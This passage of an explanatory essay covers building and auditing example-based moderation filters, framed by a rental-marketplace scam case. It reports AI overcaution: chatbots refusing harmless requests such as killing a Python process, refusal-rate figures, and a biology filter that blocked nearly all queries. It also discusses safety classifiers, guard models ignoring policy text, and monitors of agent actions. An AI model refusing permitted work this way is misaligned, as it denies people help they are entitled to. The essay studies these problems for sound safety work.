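Moderators usually collect the most obvious violations first. If the marketplace had stored only the flagged message at 9, the exemplar model would flag the lure at 1 with a probability of 0.005. A probability this low looks like a confident judgment that the message is acceptable, so the designer could not tell from the scores that the stored examples were missing a variety of lure.

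A language model can sometimes use what it already knows to recognize a kind of unwanted text that is missing from its examples. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) gave a model a prompt with labeled examples of unwanted text, which included toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews. They then removed all the toxic comments from the examples and tested whether the model would still flag such comments as harmful. With enough examples of spam and negative reviews, the model caught more than 98% of the toxic comments. When there were few other examples, adding one or two toxic comments improved the result sharply, but adding four or eight helped little more.

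The model probably recognized toxic comments because it had learned in training that people object to them. It's less likely to have learned that a marketplace objects to "I'll explain how my other tenants do it". The test also counted only the toxic comments that the model caught, so a prompt that makes a model flag everything would score well, although here performance on the other two kinds of text stayed stable.

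Adding varieties can also increase false positives. When the three kinds of unwanted text shared the single label "harmful", the model wrongly flagged more acceptable texts than when it looked for each kind separately. Zhang, Zhang and Mi suggest that the model learned a broader idea of harm from the mixture. Adding written definitions to the prompt reduced these false positives and raised the best F1 score from 91.8% to 93.4%. In the Delft hate-speech study, by contrast, adding definitions to examples mostly made no difference or slightly lowered the score. This may be because "hate speech" already has a fairly settled meaning, whereas a label that covers both insults and gloomy film reviews needs explaining.

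Variants of a single case can help or hurt. In another test, the researchers reworded 100 texts of each unwanted kind to different degrees. With nearly 200 other examples already in its prompt, the model caught about 97% of lightly reworded toxic comments and 93% of heavily reworded ones. Adding the original comment and one reworded version to the prompt raised the detection rate to over 99% at every level of rewording.

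For spam, including two or more altered versions in the prompt could make the filter worse. With four heavily altered versions, the filter caught fewer than 90% of new ones, compared with about 98% when the prompt contained neither the original nor any variants. The researchers suggest that heavily altered spam messages had little in common and confused the model. This is a reason to use proliferation carefully, although random changes to wording are much cruder than a language model's rewrites.

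### Labels on only one side

The exemplar formula divides a message's similarity to the flagged examples by its similarity to all the examples. If the designer supplies only flagged examples, S_allow is zero and every message has a probability of 1 of being flagged. With only allowed examples, that probability is always 0.

Piao and colleagues produced the second kind of filter in practice. They wrote five policies for the same set of images, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a picture of a kiss. They trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. Each test prompt included the text of the policy the model was supposed to apply.

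| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

L1 is scored by accuracy and the other policies by F1. After supervised training on L1, the model labeled every image safe, so it was always right under L1 and caught no unsafe images under the other policies. It was given a written policy each time, but its answers did not depend on it. Every training answer had been "safe", so the training never rewarded the model for using the policy.

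Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse, but the model learned very little from it, since it still wrongly flagged half the images under L1. Training on L5, which labels 59% of the images unsafe, caused much less trouble than training on L1. Piao and colleagues describe severe drops on L1 and L2 after supervised training on L5, but the table shows drops of only about 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2.

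Allowed examples can also help a filter catch more unwanted cases. Suppose the marketplace will let the filter wrongly flag at most 1% of honest messages. A filter trained on few honest messages about deposits may give some of them a score of 0.8. The designer then has to set the threshold above 0.8, and scams that score 0.7 get through. If training on more honest examples lowers the honest messages' scores to 0.3, the designer can lower the threshold and catch the scams.

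Sharma and colleagues measured this effect for chemical weapons. They trained their classifiers with and without examples generated from the list of harmless categories, using the same pool of ordinary prompts and responses both times. At fixed limits on false positives, adding the harmless-category examples to this pool improved detection of attacks by over 40%.

They also tried leaving out one part of the list at a time. The three parts covered harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Removing any of them made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks responses, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers. Harmless chemistry contains the near misses, but a classifier also has to learn that harmful requests such as planning a bank robbery are outside its task.

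*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive to explain why both near and distant examples are needed. A filter may flag a question about fire investigation because it resembles one about arson, or it may flag an ordinary request because of odd formatting or an aggressive tone. Harmless near misses correct the first problem, and a broad sample of everyday requests corrects the second. About 48% of the HaloGuard training data is harmless text close to a particular boundary, 17% is general harmless text, and 35% is harmful text.

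### Shared features and over-refusal

Flagged examples often share a feature unrelated to why they are unwanted. If the marketplace's first ten scams came from one fraudster who begins every message with "Dear guest", a filter could learn to flag the greeting. Adding more of that person's scams would reinforce the mistake, but a few messages from honest hosts who use the same greeting would reduce it. Length can also mislead a filter, as the kNNGuard audit found when it compared long prompts with short stored examples.

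Astroware AI disguises harmful requests as fiction or encodes them in unusual formats. It does the same to harmless requests, because otherwise a filter might learn that role-play is unsafe. It likewise includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages.

The best-known result of such shortcuts is a chatbot that refuses harmless requests because they contain alarming words. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, could make a language model substantially safer, but that too many made it refuse safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones. The researchers measured these refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, plus 200 unsafe ones for comparison, that Paul Röttger and colleagues had released earlier that year. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping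 a computer program. If nearly every training request that contains "kill" is harmful, a model can fit the examples by refusing any request that contains the word.

Recent chatbots seldom make such mistakes on broad tests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how often its models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 refused none of them, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, the rates were 0.34%, 0.47% and 1.54%, respectively.

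Refusal rates on harmless requests can be 0.59% on one set and 37% on another that covers a narrow subject. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, tested models on 100 benign biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the benign sequences and 57 of the stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two groups better, refusing 18 benign sequences and 71 stand-ins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

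Filters have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. Of 1,000 real chemistry-related queries, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the chatbot had not refused, about nine times the 0.38-percentage-point increase they measured across all traffic.

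When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness, larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions. They conclude that the smaller ones mostly lacked the ability to understand difficult chemistry. The choice of examples may also have contributed, because the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and a classifier that learned mainly from such explanations might not recognize an advanced question as harmless. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it did not vary the difficulty of the harmless examples. In preliminary tests, false positives fell after the researchers added harmless categories that an earlier version had over-refused and retrained the classifier, which suggests that examples matter.

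Anthropic used a similar remedy for biology in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer. When the filter flags a query, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the filter. This change cut biology blocks by about 85%.

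As a safety margin, the new filter still blocks some queries that Anthropic considers very likely benign. It also blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which can serve both medical and harmful purposes. Some of the remaining refusals therefore result from policy, and better-chosen examples would not remove them.

### Unequal numbers

Storing ten copies of each allowed message in the exemplar model adds no new information about hosts, but it lowers the probability of flagging the message at 2 from 0.67 to 0.17, because it multiplies S_allow by ten and leaves S_flag unchanged. Dividing each total by the number of examples in its category would restore 0.67. The prototype model doesn't need this correction, since copying every member of a category doesn't change the average.

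Correcting for unequal numbers of examples in each category is sometimes a mistake. If 95% of a marketplace's messages are honest and the examples are a random sample, their proportions are evidence that a doubtful message is probably honest. But if a moderator saved every scam and only a handful of honest messages, the proportions reflect what the moderator chose to save. A designer can separate how the categories differ from how common each one is by giving them equal weight and then choosing a threshold that suits the real proportions.

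A correction can also fail when other examples outnumber it. Zhang, Zhang and Mi imagined a user who did not want toxic comments blocked, and added toxic comments labeled "benign" to the prompt. One or two of these were enough when the prompt contained few other examples, but they worked less well as the number of spam and sentiment examples grew, even though none of those examples concerned toxic comments. With at least four relabeled comments, the model allowed toxic comments more reliably. When the prompt contained 128 other examples, eight relabeled comments and a written statement that toxic text counted as benign succeeded about 99% of the time.

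The other examples probably reinforced a general idea of harm that included toxicity. A marketplace could have the same problem if it decided to allow small cash fees and added one example of an allowed fee to a prompt full of scams. Stating the exception in a sentence would help, as would giving several examples of it. In the experiment, relabeling toxic comments as benign also made the model less likely to flag acceptable texts of other kinds, so even a narrow exception can shift the rest of the boundary.

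### Examples from a different source

Public datasets are convenient, but the people who wrote their texts may not write like a filter's users. Zhang, Zhang and Mi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and 48 randomly chosen examples. The model had an F1 score of 88.7% on the public datasets but 79.5% on posts from Mastodon, a social network. The model's examples of negative sentiment came from film reviews and its examples of spam came from text messages, while many of the harmful Mastodon posts expressed personal frustration.

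The obvious remedy is to use examples from Mastodon, but this lowered the score further. It rose only when each example also had a short written reason for its label:

| Source of examples | Precision | Recall | Acceptable posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 79.5% |
| Mastodon posts | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.0% |
| Mastodon posts with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 87.5% |

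The researchers suggest that real posts are too noisy for a model to learn much from their labels alone. Nearly a third of the 3,000 test posts fitted more than one category. For example, an enthusiastic remark about a television show contained profanity, so the annotators marked it both benign and toxic. Giving a reason for a label of "benign" or "harmful" shows which feature of such a post determined it, which the label alone doesn't.

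More specific labels seem to have helped in the same way. When the model had to choose among "toxic", "spam", "negative" and "benign", Mastodon examples without reasons raised the average F1 score from 71.2% to 77.9%, and adding reasons raised it to 81.4%. Spam improved the most, from 30.1% with public examples to 77.7% with Mastodon posts. Real examples can therefore help even without explanations, as long as the labels are informative enough.

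It's unclear how much the source of the examples contributed to the 87.5%, because the study did not add reasons to the public examples. Doing so might have improved their results just as much. Another language model wrote the reasons after seeing the correct labels, and nobody systematically checked whether the reasons were sound. The version with reasons also missed more harmful posts than the version with public examples (20% compared with 12%).

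The test posts were also not a random sample of Mastodon. The researchers had the model sort 15,000 posts, then took 1,500 of the 2,384 it judged harmful and 1,500 of the 12,616 it judged benign. This gave them enough harmful posts to study, but it underrepresents the harmful posts the model overlooked. The model would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful posts in an ordinary stream.

### Which cases to label next

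A moderator with time to label ten more messages can choose typical ones, varied ones, ones the filter classifies with low confidence, or ones it misclassifies. The best choice depends partly on how many labels already exist. In 2022, Guy Hacohen, Avihu Dekel and Daphna Weinshall found that typical examples are best when only a few can be labeled, and less representative ones are better when many can be. A new filter first needs labels that show roughly where the main groups of messages are, and after that, labeling another ordinary booking message adds little.

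In 1994, David Lewis and William Gale tested a method that selects for labeling the documents a text classifier classifies with the least certainty, and reported that it reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 500. In the marketplace's original example, the method would select messages near 2.35 and 7.15, where a new label can move the cutoff. But if the filter had been trained with only the blatant lure at 9, the method would not select the lure at 1, because the filter would already classify it as acceptable with near certainty.

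Choosing examples for variety can find that lure. If the labeled messages are at 4, 5 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, a program that looks for the message farthest from its nearest labeled one would pick the message at 1. In a real embedding space, the farthest messages may be garbled or in another language, so this method can waste a moderator's time. Sorting messages into clusters and taking one from the center of each, as the Delft study did, is less likely to pick odd messages but may miss a rare trick.

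The designer can also pick new examples for the prompt with every message. Zhang, Zhang and Mi found that when the model had to detect all three kinds of harm, examples similar to the new text worked better than random ones if the prompt held only a few, but random ones worked better if it held many. Llama's best F1 score was 91.8% with 192 random examples and 86.3% with similar ones, although both methods split the examples equally between the two labels. The researchers suggest that variety matters more than similarity once there are enough examples. Similar examples did better in every comparison in the Delft study, but its prompts held only eight.

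Labeling the filter's mistakes adds examples where the boundary is wrong. Sharma and colleagues did this when they added the harmless categories that their classifier had over-refused. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be labeled. Honest hosts complain when the marketplace blocks their messages, while fraudsters whose messages get through have no reason to report it, and tenants may not discover the fraud for weeks. A collection built from complaints therefore tends to gain allowed examples faster than flagged ones. In the exemplar model, each allowed message added makes the filter more permissive, even if every label is correct.

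## How to audit a specification made of examples

If honest hosts complain more often than fraudsters do, a filter can become too permissive, and checking labels one at a time won't reveal the problem. An auditor has to check whether the examples agree with one another, whether they express what the author wants, and whether the system follows them. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the others. The prototype model misclassified two of its own four training messages, although their labels were correct. A system can also faithfully follow examples that their author would reject after seeing the results.

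### What to record with each example

Common-law courts have long had to keep large collections of individual decisions usable. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes it, a precedent contains a holding, which is the rule for later cases, and facts that illustrate how to apply it. The judge's reasons help later judges when several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well. An example with only a label has the facts and the outcome but nothing to help a later reader choose between rules. A fuller record might look like this:

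| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | "The cleaner takes $60 in cash when you check out." |
| Label | Flag |
| Reason | The tenant can't decline the fee, and mandatory fees must go through the checkout. |
| Source | A tenant's complaint; two moderators labeled it separately |
| Date | March 2026, under the January fee policy |
| Contrasting case | "The cleaner can come midweek for $60 in cash if you'd like." Allow |

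A later moderator can learn from the reason that the $60 is irrelevant, and an auditor can use the contrasting case to test whether the system ignores it. The source shows whether a message came from a complaint, a random sample or a language model, so the auditor can check whether one of these dominates the collection.

The date identifies labels that a policy change may have made obsolete. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. They labeled 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and a policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. Their system stores a reason with each case but doesn't use the reasons when it classifies a new post. A mistaken reason would therefore mislead the auditor without affecting any verdict, so reasons need checking too.

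Requiring a reason has a drawback, because people often agree on a label without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and regards it as a useful way for courts to settle cases. The marketplace can keep such a label and record both reasons. The auditor can then use the disagreement to identify new messages that people are likely to label differently.

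### Do the examples agree with one another?

A program can find many contradictions by embedding every example and pairing it with the nearest example that has the opposite label. A person then reads the pairs, closest first. Suppose the marketplace has flagged the cleaner's $60 but allowed "Our cleaner collects $50 in cash on the last day." The reader can correct one label, record a difference that justifies both, or send the pair to whoever sets the policy. If the only difference is $10, keeping both labels would create a price limit that nobody decided on.

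Labels can also conflict when the messages look nothing alike. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains a test from legal theory, the result model, which the philosopher John Horty introduced. A precedent decides a new case if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. A collection is inconsistent if any case in it breaks this constraint. In the marketplace, a compulsory payment, a large sum and payment outside the checkout all count toward flagging. If the cleaner's $60 is flagged, a compulsory $400 linen charge that the caretaker collects in cash must be flagged too. Labeling the linen charge "allow" would contradict the flag on the cleaner's $60.

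To run this test, the designer has to list the relevant features and say which way each one counts. The test also leaves many cases open. For example, a flag on a small compulsory payment doesn't determine the label of a large optional one.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) applies a related test to additions, accepting a new case only if the collection remains consistent. The marketplace should repeat such a test with every new example, because even a label that follows an earlier decision can settle something new. Suppose one moderator flags a small fee because it is compulsory, and another later flags a small compulsory fee for the same reason, even though the listing had disclosed it. Nobody had decided whether disclosure excuses a compulsory fee, and the second decision sets a precedent that it doesn't. Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon observed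 in 2012 that following a precedent can change the law in this way. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021), which discusses their finding, adds that such a decision needn't reverse the outcome of any case the precedents had already settled.

Consistency within the collection doesn't show that another person would have chosen the same labels. To find out, two people should label the same messages without conferring. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading when most messages are acceptable. Suppose two moderators each flag 10 of 100 messages and agree on 90. They have both flagged only 5 of the 15 messages that either of them flagged. If each had picked 10 messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

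kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Lu and colleagues reviewed a random 10% of their labels double-blind in each of five rounds, and required relabeling unless agreement exceeded 95%.

Double labeling takes a lot of staff time. *CoPE* saves some of it with a procedure called binocular labeling, which varies the wording of the policy instead of the person:

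1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labeling tool applies both versions to the same content.
3. People review only the items on which the two labels differ, and keep whichever label is more faithful to the original draft.
4. They revise the draft to remove the ambiguities they found, and repeat the process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

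The mismatches are good evidence of vague wording, because both versions are supposed to mean the same thing. But one tool produces both sets of labels, so if it makes the same mistake under both wordings, the labels match and no person reviews them. An auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the matches.

A designer who has only examples could adapt the method by splitting them into two similar halves and giving each half separately to the same model. If a message gets different verdicts, the examples don't settle it firmly. Some mismatches will occur only because each half has fewer examples than the full set.

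### Do they express what the author wants?

Two moderators can agree on labels that the designer never intended, and the designer can overlook what the examples imply. One way to catch this is to have a language model write the rule that the examples seem to follow, then ask the designer to correct it. Given the marketplace's original four messages, a model might write, "Flag requests for payment outside the checkout unless the amount is small." If the designer objects that the pool heating was acceptable because it was optional, rather than because the amount was small, the objection reveals a criterion that none of the labels stated.

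Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated the first part of this. Their data consisted of pairs of responses, with a label showing which response somebody preferred. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles by their embeddings.
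3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the data, and the program counts how often the result matches the original choice.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

A model that sees only the finished list of principles then tries to reproduce the choices. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed human preferences, so the label favored the response people had liked less. GPT-4o wrote principles from 65 reversed pairs, which raised its agreement with other reversed pairs from 27% to 66%. The principles captured a good deal of an unusual preference but also lost much of it, since guessing would have given 50%. Findeis and colleagues call the list a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the data.

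Several rules can fit the same examples, so the author should see more than one. The model can write three or four, and a program can search for messages on which they disagree. Asking the author to label one of those messages is a better test than asking whether a rule looks right, since people may approve a plausible rule without thinking through its consequences. For example, the rules "outside and compulsory" and "outside and large" disagree on the message about the cleaner's $60.

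Other systems use model-written rules directly. In *MAC* (2026), a model uses examples of its mistakes to write rules for marking private information. Each rule must specify what to mark and then what not to mark. In *CHAIRO* (2026), a model writes a moderation rule based on what a case shares with similar cases. An author could correct either kind of rule in the same way.

Even when an author approves a rule, a system may not apply it as the author understood it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this across three datasets and six models in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They compared a language model that chose between two responses using a list of inferred principles with a program that applied each principle separately and took a majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Two different models applying the same principle agreed on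 which response it favored about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model applied it twice.

Using counterexamples to rewrite weak principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78% but barely changed agreement between models. Clifford and colleagues suggest showing people the examples with unstable verdicts so they can revise the principles. For the marketplace, those would be the messages on which models still disagree after a rule has been corrected.

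A written rule can only describe distinctions that somebody has noticed. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to find more. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law and held workshops with 20 legal experts, who identified the details that would affect an appropriate answer. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data. A language model then wrote versions of the question in which the advertisers collected nothing, collected data for themselves, or shared it with the company.

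In the final stage of the proposal, members of the public rate possible responses to each version and improve the wording. Feng and colleagues note that a case makes a weak precedent if people have no firm view on it. Their paper describes how to build the collection but doesn't test whether an AI system behaves better with it. The middle stage is still useful for an audit. The marketplace could ask experienced hosts and fraud investigators what matters about a cash fee, then vary those details in the cleaner's message, such as whether the listing mentioned the fee and whether it goes to the cleaner or the host.

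So far, "the author" has meant whoever controls the collection, but the hosts and investigators may want different things. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" that would maintain a public repository of decided cases with the reasoning behind each one. That may be more than cleaning fees require, but anyone auditing for intent still has to state whose intent they checked.

### Does the system follow them?

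The simplest behavioral test is to check whether the system judges its own examples correctly. GPT-4 failed this test for one participant in the YouTube study. If the system passes, the auditor can measure each example's influence by removing it, rebuilding the system, and counting how many verdicts change on a fixed set of test messages. These messages don't need labels, because the auditor only checks whether the verdicts change.

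For instance, the exemplar model from the one-number example can be tested on a set of ten messages, one at each whole score from 1 to 10. With all four examples, it flags the messages at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10.

| Example removed | Changed verdicts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged message at 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 get through |
| Flagged message at 9 | 3 | 8, 9 and 10 get through |
| Allowed message at 4 | 2 | The model flags 3 and 7, both narrowly |
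| Allowed message at 5 | 1 | The model flags 7 |

An auditor with little time should check the labels of the most influential examples first. An example may still be important even if removing it alone changes no verdicts. If the collection contained two copies of the message at 1, removing one would change nothing, but removing both would change two verdicts. The auditor should therefore also try removing groups of examples, such as all those from one source or one month. Lu and colleagues advise against storing many nearly identical cases, because they can repeat the same labeling mistake and outvote everything else.

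A trained classifier needs retraining after every removal, so testing examples in groups may be the only practical option. Language models also add noise. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol summarize the same posts five times, the five most similar stored cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. An auditor should first repeat the test with the examples unchanged, then treat only changes beyond that baseline as the effect of a removal.

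Reversing a label tests whether the system follows a change of policy. After the revision that affected 10,000 posts, Lu and colleagues updated the labels in their library without retraining anything. Average recall across four levels of risk fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. A competing system also retrieves cases from an editable library but has a trained model make the decision, and its recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. The first system may have adapted better because its stored labels directly determine the verdict.

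The auditor should then use near misses to check whether the system responds to the right details. For every contrasting case on record, the verdict should change when the decisive detail changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the greeting or the currency.

These tests give little information about messages unlike any of the examples. To see how common such messages are, the auditor can take a random sample of recent traffic, measure each message's distance to its nearest example, and read the farthest ones. If many of them concern ski storage, the collection needs examples about it. Lu and colleagues build this check into their system. It retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post and counts a case's vote only if the similarity reaches that case's own threshold. If none does, the system sends the post to a person.

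A short distance is weaker evidence that a message is covered. The fraudulent payment link with one wrong letter lies very close to genuine examples, so a map of distances would show it as well covered.

### What the error rates mean

After these checks, somebody will want to know how often the filter is wrong. Suppose an auditor draws 300 messages at random, labels them carefully, and finds that the filter classified every one correctly. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

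p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the filter makes no errors on 300 test messages, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single error would raise it to about 1.6%. These figures hold only if the labels are right, the messages are a random sample of the traffic the filter will face, and the designer hasn't used those messages to adjust the filter.

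A filter that catches nothing can also have a low overall error rate. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no harmful messages, and a filter that allowed everything would then get a perfect score. To show that a filter misses at most 1% of harmful messages, the auditor needs about 300 harmful messages, and finding them by random sampling would mean reading about 3 million messages. Confirmed scams are easier to obtain, but they include only the scams that somebody noticed.

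The rarity of harm also affects how to interpret a flag. Consider a filter that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. The table shows what it would do with a million messages:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages flagged | Acceptable messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 3,960 | 71% |
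| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |

The filter is the same in every row. In a test with equal numbers of scams and honest messages, over 99% of its flags would be correct. But on a marketplace where 1 message in 10,000 is a scam, it would flag about 42 honest hosts for every fraudster. That may be tolerable if a flag sends the message to a moderator, but not if it suspends the listing.

For half of the flags to be correct at that rate of harm, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 acceptable messages. Three hundred tests without a false positive can't establish a rate nearly that low. By the same approximation, the auditor would need to test more than 30,000 acceptable messages without a false positive.

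### Are rules easier to audit?

A designer can check a paragraph against their intent much faster than a thousand labeled messages, so it helps to turn the examples into a written rule for review. But reading a rule doesn't show that the system applies it, so a written rule still needs some auditing.

Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this directly in *LPG* (May 2026). They took conversations that broke a rule in a supplied list and deleted only the rules that each conversation violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy on another test also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules.

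They then built their own filter, LPG, which cites a rule for each verdict. They trained it on varied lists of rules so that it couldn't rely on memorized ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an August audit, applied the deletion test to 182 cases that LPG had flagged. Deleting the violated rule changed the verdict in 44.5% of them. Replacing it with a rule that permitted the same behavior changed the verdict in only 7.1%. LPG could reliably identify the relevant rule when asked, so even a correct citation is poor evidence that the rule determined the verdict.

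Some of these verdicts may be sensible in practice, because a model that flags a dangerous request without an explicit rule provides a margin of safety. That reason would not apply if the marketplace deleted its ban on cash fees and the filter kept blocking them.

Models can also respond inconsistently to an edit. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that chooses between "compliant" and "violating" and also gives a separate safety verdict. When the researchers shortened a data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the safety verdict changed correctly in all six test cases, but the choice remained "compliant" each time.

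Training can make models depend more on the policy text. *SingGuard* (2026) edits the rules during training and recomputes the correct label each time, and CoPE trains on policies that give contradictory labels to the same content. In both cases, a model that ignores the policy will often be wrong. The August result for LPG is still a reason to test models trained this way.

An auditor can test a rule the same way as an example, by deleting it and seeing how the model's behavior changes, so rules have no special advantage in auditing behavior. Auditing rules also requires examples. Palla and colleagues point out that checking whether a prompt conveys a policy's intent to a model is difficult, and often means comparing the model's decisions with labels from people.

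### When a perfect filter is possible

No audit of this kind can certify that a filter makes no mistakes, and for some policies no such filter can exist. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that a filter can make no mistakes of either kind exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. The proof assumes that the language model can produce every finite string of symbols and that the filter is an algorithm that always gives an answer.

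An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose a perfect filter exists. The model can produce every string, so the filter must classify every string correctly, which makes it an algorithm that decides the policy. If the filter also needs the prompt as input, a program can find a suitable prompt for any string by trying prompts and random seeds in order.

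An algorithm can decide whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever take some harmful action. If you add a harmful action to the end of a harmless program, the new program is harmful if and only if the original eventually stops. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do. For an undecidable policy, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted strings.

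The theorem's conditions matter in practice because real systems limit the length of their outputs. That leaves only finitely many strings, and a perfect filter for a finite set always exists in principle, though the proof doesn't show how to build it. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate, since the infinitely many mistakes might all be on strings that nobody ever sees. But a low average gives little protection against an attacker who searches for those strings. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can be perfect if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one. It may be impossible to predict from an AI agent's code whether it will ever send money to an outside account, but a payment system can check each transfer when the agent requests it.

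A finite set of examples leaves infinitely many strings unlabeled, so it is compatible with both decidable and undecidable policies. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a set of examples until somebody specifies how the examples extend to new cases. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the assumed adversary. An auditor can at least test a claim of that form.

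### Should the designer publish the examples?

Publishing the examples would let hosts see what the marketplace accepts and let outsiders repeat the audit. CoPE notes that platforms rarely release the internal test sets they use to validate their systems, which makes independent evaluation difficult. A public collection would also reveal unannounced changes, such as a label changed from "allow" to "flag".

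Publishing the full collection would also help people who want to get around the filter. They could look for kinds of message unlike any flagged example, or imitate the allowed ones. A published rule has gaps too, but a full collection of examples shows more precisely where the filter's decisions rest on evidence and where they are guesses. Keeping the collection secret offers limited protection if a fraudster can open new accounts and see which messages get through. Secrecy works better when attempts are expensive or risky.

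The designer can publish the written policy, the reasons, and a selection of cases on both sides of the boundary, which would give honest hosts most of what they need. The designer should keep the test set private, along with examples of any trick that is still in use. A designer who tunes a filter to a public test set can no longer use that set to estimate the filter's error rate. Some examples are real people's messages, so the marketplace should rewrite them before publication.

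Outside auditors can examine the complete collection under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates they find. They should look at what the filter blocks as well as what it misses. Amer and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't assume that withholding blocked material is harmless, and that it can be reviewed without being disclosed indiscriminately.

How much to publish depends largely on how much harm a miss could do. If a marketplace misses a lure, a tenant may lose a deposit, so the marketplace can be fairly open, especially about old tricks. In a filter for chemical weapons, a single miss could be catastrophic, and the flagged examples may themselves be dangerous. The filter's designer has good reason to publish only general categories and measured error rates, and to show the examples to a few trusted auditors.
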